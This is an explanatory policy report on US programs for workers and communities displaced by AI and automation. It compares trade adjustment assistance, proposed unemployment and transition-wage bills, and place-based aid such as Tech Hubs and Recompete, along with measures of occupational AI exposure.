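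Hyman, who also co-wrote the WIOA study of AI-exposed workers, reached a more favorable result in 2018. Some government investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry, so workers with similar cases could get different answers by chance. Using 20 years of Census Bureau data, Hyman found that workers who retrained through TAA earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up about $10,000 while training. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short.

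The two studies differ partly because Hyman followed people for longer. Suppose a two-year course costs a worker $15,000 a year in lost pay and then raises their pay by $6,000 a year. Four years after starting the course, the worker is still $18,000 behind. They break even after seven years and are $18,000 ahead after ten. Mathematica's participants were also looking for work around the time of the Great Recession, and they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the data did not capture. Hyman's method handles such differences better, but its results apply mainly to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator could change the decision.

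In 2017 Muro and Parilla wrote that TAA "doesn't work that well", citing research showing that most workers displaced by trade ended up relying on Social Security and disability benefits instead of TAA's retraining. That may reflect TAA's limited reach more than the quality of its training. By one estimate, competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Equitable Growth notes that each year from 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers and fewer than 50,000 began training. Even workers who qualified often waited months or years for help.

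On this evidence, limited reach was the bigger flaw, and a universal benefit would remove the eligibility test based on the cause of job loss, which kept so many people out. But removing the test isn't enough. WIOA's program for displaced workers already has no such test, yet it served fewer than 2 million people from 2013 to 2015, while employers displaced 7.4 million. WIOA's general program for adults gave more than self-service help to 3.7 million people, including some displaced workers, but the two programs' counts overlap. Automatic enrollment would bring in more people only if there were money for counselors and courses.

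### Help for everyone, or only for workers displaced by AI?

By June 2026 Congress and the states had so many proposals on AI and work that Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) called the result "a soup, not a plan". The main dispute about help for displaced workers is who should qualify.

Supporters of universal help often start with unemployment insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors unemployment insurance because it already exists in all 50 states and can respond to many kinds of shock. Equitable Growth adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

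AI's role in a layoff would also be hard to prove. Imagine that a call center buys an AI system, loses a large client and lays off 40 people in the same month. An official would have to decide how many of the 40 lost their jobs to AI, and under a test as strict as TAA's in 1962, the answer might be none. Refusing benefits can also cause resentment. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote in the 2004 US election, and reduced it more where a larger share of workers had applied for TAA without success.

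The case for separate aid for workers displaced by AI is that AI may shrink whole occupations, so these workers cannot simply do the same job for another employer. *Resilient by Design* therefore proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give them longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The proposal would shift its emphasis to an income guarantee if joblessness became widespread and lasting. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* also targets AI-driven disruption and provides the cost estimates that the 2019 proposal lacked.

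Equitable Growth suggests a compromise, with much better support for all displaced workers and extra help for those most affected by AI. To avoid judging each case, the government could list high-risk occupations and let anyone who loses a job in one qualify automatically. Some of those who qualify would have lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. Equitable Growth accepts this because administrators of Trade Adjustment Assistance spent too much effort on screening out ineligible workers.

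In October 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft bill that also combines general and AI-specific aid. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits by 2028, the six months that Muro and colleagues recommended. According to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

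Workers displaced by AI could also receive "Transition Wages" while they retrain. Blake says these would last up to 26 additional weeks but also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. If each worker has to prove that AI took their job, the program could repeat TAA's early failure. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a separate bill that would raise money for worker assistance by taxing data center operators and ending some of their tax breaks.

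Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would have the AI industry pay into an "AI Horizon Fund". In his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), supporters say the fund would help pay for training and national service jobs, alongside stronger unemployment benefits.

| | Who would qualify | Main help | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 benefit | All displaced workers | Counseling, training, up to two years of income support | Not specified |
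| Wyden's bills | Unemployed workers generally, with extra pay for those displaced by AI | Longer unemployment benefits, Transition Wages | Tax on data centers |
| Kelly's bill | Workers at all stages of their careers | Training, national service jobs, stronger unemployment benefits | AI industry |
| Equitable Growth | All displaced workers, with some extra help for AI | Faster aid, better training, income support | Possibly taxes on those who profit most from AI |

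Taxes on the AI industry would supply the funding that the 2019 proposal lacked. But the revenue would depend on data centers and company profits rather than on how many people were out of work, so it might fall short when more people needed help. The taxes would also make AI somewhat more expensive, while Muro, Maxim and Whiton wanted firms to adopt it faster.

Solon and Gramm reject the whole approach in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, arguing that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Their warning applies most to long benefits that don't require people to accept work, and least to wage insurance, which pays only people who have taken a job. The opposite problem is that unemployed people may get no help at all. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims did not rise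 with unemployment in 2026, which researchers partly blame on differing state rules.

None of the bills was close to becoming law. Blake noted that when Wyden released the draft, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

A benefit that requires a layoff also misses the beginners whom firms have stopped hiring. Wyden's bill includes an allowance for jobseekers whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as gig workers, and this might reach some of these beginners. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, hopes Kelly's national service jobs would give beginners the work experience they can no longer get from employers.

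## Aid for hard-hit places

When a large employer cuts jobs, it also hurts people who never worked there. If a plant lays off 500 workers who each earned $50,000 and spent 30 percent of their pay at local businesses, those businesses could lose up to $7.5 million a year in sales until the workers find other jobs. The businesses may then lay off staff of their own, leaving the former plant workers to compete for fewer local jobs. Muro and colleagues therefore end their agenda with help for whole communities.

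They also based the case for aid on geographic differences in their forecast. In metropolitan areas with fewer than 250,000 people, machines could do 48 percent of the average worker's tasks, and in industrial towns such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina, the figure reached 55 percent. Among the 100 largest areas, education accounted for most of the variation. Exposure was 49 percent in Toledo, Ohio, and 39 percent in Washington, D.C. These gaps matter more because small towns have fewer alternative employers than big cities.

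### The proposed tools

The federal government already had several programs for struggling regions. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Department of Commerce, gives grants to distressed communities, and separate agencies serve Appalachia and the Mississippi Delta. Muro and colleagues considered these programs useful but underfunded, scattered and poorly connected to job training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. They cite one evaluation that found incomes and population grew faster in Appalachia than in a control group. Another found that EDA programs tend to create jobs, but found less certain evidence that they raise incomes or get unemployed people back to work.

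Trade Adjustment Assistance included a program for communities from 1974 to 1982 and again from 2009 to 2011. The second version paid for local planning and community college courses.

Muro and colleagues would begin with training linked to local employers. Their example is SkillUp, a program in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that helps firms identify the jobs they will need to fill, then assesses workers' skills and plans training for those jobs. Studies of employer-specific training have been favorable, but the approach depends on firms that expect to hire, and a town that has just lost its main employer may have few of them.

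Muro and colleagues also want to help local firms adopt new technology. They propose expanding the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a 30-year-old network that advises small and medium-sized manufacturers in all 50 states, to include AI and service companies. Although this would encourage more automation, it could protect jobs in towns whose factories compete with factories elsewhere. Such a town could lose some factory jobs when its own factory automates, but it could lose all of them if a rival automates first.

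For the hardest-hit places, Muro, Maxim and Whiton expect governments will need hiring credits, job subsidies or even job guarantees. The subsidies would cover only new hires, to avoid paying for existing jobs. That rule works poorly unless it also requires the firm's total staff to grow. A warehouse with 200 workers that replaces a fifth of them every year makes 40 new hires a year without adding any jobs.

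Muro and colleagues were more guarded about Opportunity Zones, where a 2017 law gives investors tax breaks. They thought the zones might help some places, and wanted states to encourage companies opening there to train people for the new jobs and hire the graduates. Without such a link to jobs, investors get the tax break whether their projects employ many people or few.

### Large support for a few places

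Muro and colleagues complain that American regional policy tends to give small grants to many places, few of which have good prospects of a turnaround. They would instead use a competition to choose about ten medium-sized metropolitan areas as "growth poles". Each would get a large package of research funding, tax benefits, infrastructure and development aid, along with investment from its state and from companies, and would spread growth to the surrounding area.

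Concentrating the money makes sense if growth leads to more growth once a place is big enough. Technology firms want to be near many specialized workers, and those workers want several possible employers nearby. A grant that brings one laboratory to a city may achieve little, because the staff will probably leave if the laboratory closes. A city with 20 such employers has a better chance of attracting more after the subsidy ends. If every place has to reach a certain size first, spreading the money evenly could leave all of them too small.

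The growth-pole idea came from earlier work by Muro and two other Brookings researchers. *The Case for Growth Centers* (Atkinson, Muro and Whiton, December 2019) expanded it into a full proposal. Robert Atkinson led the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF's *Nation Can Spread Growth Across Country by Investing in Innovation Centers* (2019) describes eight to ten centers, all away from existing technology hubs, with ten years of federal support. The plan would cost $100 billion over those ten years, according to ITIF (2024), or at least $1 billion a year for each center.

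Small towns and rural areas lose most from the choice to focus aid on growth poles. They were the most exposed places in the January forecast, but they are too small to become growth poles and benefit only if a pole is close enough to provide jobs or customers. A successful pole may also draw away their young people. Larger places that lose the competition could also be worse off if Congress pays for the winners by cutting ordinary grants.

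Critics also doubted that government could pick the right places. Axios' *Kick-starting tech hubs beyond the usual-suspect cities* (2019) reports that Muro and Atkinson answered by citing Silicon Valley and North Carolina's Research Triangle, which federal investment had helped start. Those cases show that public money can help build a hub, but not how often it fails.

### The precedent of military base closures

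Muro and colleagues looked to the Department of Defense for a model of community aid. When the department closes a base, its Office of Economic Adjustment pays for a local recovery plan, helps the community find new uses for the site and guides it to other federal money. A base closure, like a factory closure, also hurts suppliers and contractors.

Muro, Maxim and Whiton cite a 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Communities told the GAO that the Defense Department's Office of Economic Adjustment was an asset. A slight majority of the places that had lost military bases had unemployment at or below the national average, and a slight majority had economic growth above the national average.

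These figures do not show that the aid caused a recovery. Roughly half of any random group of places might do better than the national average, so a slight majority is close to the expected result if neither the closures nor the aid had any lasting effect. The aid may have offset serious damage, or the damage may have been small to begin with. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison with similar communities that lost bases and got no help.

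Unemployment can also fall because people leave. If 4,000 people in a workforce of 50,000 are unemployed, the rate is 8 percent. If 1,500 of them move away, the rate drops to about 5 percent without anyone finding a job.

Even if the aid for communities that lost military bases worked, it would be hard to copy for places that lose jobs to AI. The government knows when and where it will close a base, and the community often gets land and buildings it can reuse. If an insurance company cuts jobs by not replacing clerks who leave, the community has no closing date to plan around and gets no property to reuse.

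### Tech Hubs and Recompete

The growth-pole idea clearly influenced federal law. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act created the Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs program (Tech Hubs). Upjohn Institute's *The CHIPS and Science Act offers funding for place-based policies* traces the program to two proposals, one of them by Muro, Whiton and Atkinson. ITIF says the 2019 growth centers report inspired the legislation, and Brookings' *What the new Tech Hubs designations mean for boosting innovation* also credits "Brookings Metro and others".

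The Tech Hubs program received far less money than proposed. Congress authorized spending of up to $10 billion over five years, but by July 2026 it had provided just over $800 million, according to the Economic Development Administration (EDA)'s *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*. The EDA named 31 hubs in October 2023 and gave 12 of them a total of $504 million in July 2024. The other 19 got $500,000 each, as did 18 regions that were still making plans.

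Six more hubs won about $210 million in January 2025, days before the change of administration. In May the new Commerce Secretary withdrew the awards. The Department of Commerce said the money had not yet been available and that officials had relied on applications almost a year old. After a new competition, the Economic Development Administration's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) named six hubs in July 2026. They include hubs for nuclear energy in Idaho and Wyoming, forest products in Maine and critical minerals in Missouri.

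The two rounds total $673 million for 18 hubs, or about $37 million each. Over five years, that is $7.5 million a year per hub, less than 1 percent of what the growth centers proposal implied. The hub grants are still large by EDA standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Development Administration* (2026) puts the average grant at $1.4 million in the agency's public works program and $650,000 in its program for areas in economic trouble.

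Tech Hubs also does not require regions to be in economic distress. Its criteria favor places that could become leaders in technologies important to security and competitiveness, so it resembles the December 2019 proposal more than the January agenda for hard-hit places.

The same law created Recompete, which is much closer to that agenda. Eligibility depends on the prime-age employment gap, which is the national share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs minus the local share, both averaged over five years. A whole local labor market qualifies with a gap of at least 2.5 percentage points. A poor community inside a more prosperous area needs a gap of at least 5 points and a median household income of no more than $75,000.

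Congress authorized $1 billion for Recompete but provided $200 million. *22 Recompete Finalists to Create Renewed Economic Opportunity Across America* reported 565 applications asking for more than $6 billion. In August 2024, six communities won a total of $184 million, according to the Economic Development Administration's *Distressed Area Recompete Pilot Program (Recompete)*. About 1 percent of applications led to a large award, which shows how many places go without when aid is concentrated.

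| | Places | Federal money | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth poles, January 2019 | About 10 medium-sized metros | Not specified | Competition |
| Growth centers, December 2019 | 8 to 10 metros | $100 billion over ten years | Promise as a new technology center |
| Tech Hubs | 18 of 31 hubs chosen for large awards | $673 million | Potential in an important technology |
| Recompete | 6 communities | $184 million | Low employment among people aged 25 to 54 |

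It is too early to judge either program by its results. Tech Hubs projects last up to five years, so some from the first round may run until 2029. The hubs also report on their own progress. The Economic Development Administration's *EDA's Recompete Program Provides Impact Communities Need Most* (2024) said that the agency was "still observing the outcomes" of the program's design. A good evaluation could compare the six Recompete winners with the 16 finalists that did not win, since all 22 had passed the first round.

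The Trump administration proposed abolishing the Economic Development Administration in the 2026 budget, but Congress gave it $466 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2025 the agency announced that it was ending three programs, including Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms, and setting aside $25 million for workforce grants linked to AI. In May 2026 it opened the AI Upskill Accelerator, which will make five to eight awards of $1 million to $8 million each to groups of employers and their training partners.

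This is close to the employer-linked training that Muro and colleagues recommended. However, applicants must show that local employers already use AI and need workers trained in it, which could be hard for a town where AI has mainly reduced hiring.

### Does AI affect the same places?

The January 2019 forecast covered every kind of automation. Ten months later, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) examined AI separately in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, using scores created by Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Webb compared the wording of patents and job descriptions, whereas McKinsey's ratings had depended on the judgment of experts, who knew robots and ordinary software best.

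Webb collected 16,400 AI patents and used a program to extract verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from their titles. The program then looked for matching pairs in the Department of Labor's occupation descriptions. An occupation scored higher if its important tasks matched common phrases in the patents. The average score was zero, and each point was one standard deviation. Market research analysts scored 3.03 and restaurant cooks −1.37. As with the earlier measure, a high score did not mean that the jobs would disappear.

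The results reversed much of the January forecast. Average exposure was 0.21 for workers with a bachelor's degree and 0.04 for workers with only a high school education, and large cities were more exposed than small towns and rural areas. Las Vegas went from fifth most exposed of the 100 largest metropolitan areas in January to third least exposed, because AI patents had little to do with hotel and restaurant work. But Greensboro, Grand Rapids and Louisville ranked among the ten most exposed both times, since many AI patents concerned manufacturing.

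Webb's patents predated ChatGPT, which led to one large error in the November study. The study was right about many well-paid professionals, but it gave office and administrative jobs a below-average score of −0.34. In 2026, Manning and Aguirre used a measure designed for language models and found that these jobs had the highest exposure of any major group.

### Where the vulnerable workers live

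High exposure is less dangerous for someone who can easily find another job. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), including Muro and Shriya Methkupally, therefore combines exposure with adaptive capacity, a measure of how well workers could manage a job loss. It scores 356 occupations on workers' savings, how well their skills fit other jobs, the density of employment where they work, and the share aged 55 or over. It weights the four factors equally and ranks the occupations by the result.

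About 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of jobs. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as software development and financial management. The 6.1 million mostly clerical workers mentioned earlier are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86 percent of them are women. In the January 2019 forecast, men were slightly more exposed than women.

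These 6.1 million workers live almost everywhere. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, their share of local employment averages 3.9 percent, and in nine out of ten areas it is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. The highest shares, up to 6.9 percent, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The share in San Jose is only 2.9 percent.

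The map probably understates the differences between places. Each occupation has a single national score for adaptive capacity, so a receptionist in Laramie is rated just as able to find new work as one in Chicago, even though someone in a small town may have far fewer openings to apply for.

### Place-based aid when losses are dispersed

If AI displaces workers in this pattern, aid for a few places, such as ten growth poles, will miss most of them because they are spread so evenly. A town with 20,000 workers and the highest share, 6.9 percent, has 1,380 vulnerable workers, while a city with a million workers and Seattle's share of 3.1 percent has 31,000. Workers can receive individual benefits wherever they live.

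There is still a good case for keeping some place-based aid. Robots and ordinary software are still replacing factory work, and towns that depend on it remain exposed to the concentrated losses that Muro and colleagues described in January 2019. Retraining does little for people who can't move and have no local jobs to train for. Manning and colleagues warn that their index works best when job losses are isolated. If AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than a worker's savings or skills. A college town whose university cuts its office staff could then need help as a community.

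The changes between the forecasts are a reason to base that help on actual employment rather than predicted exposure. Recompete's test does this, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused the losses. But the test uses a five-year average, which responds slowly. If employment in a town falls from the national rate of 80 percent to 70 percent and stays there, the measured gap after one year is only 2 points, too small for the town to qualify as a labor market. It would qualify in the second year, when the gap reaches 4 points. A shorter average would bring help sooner but let in more places with only a temporary slump.
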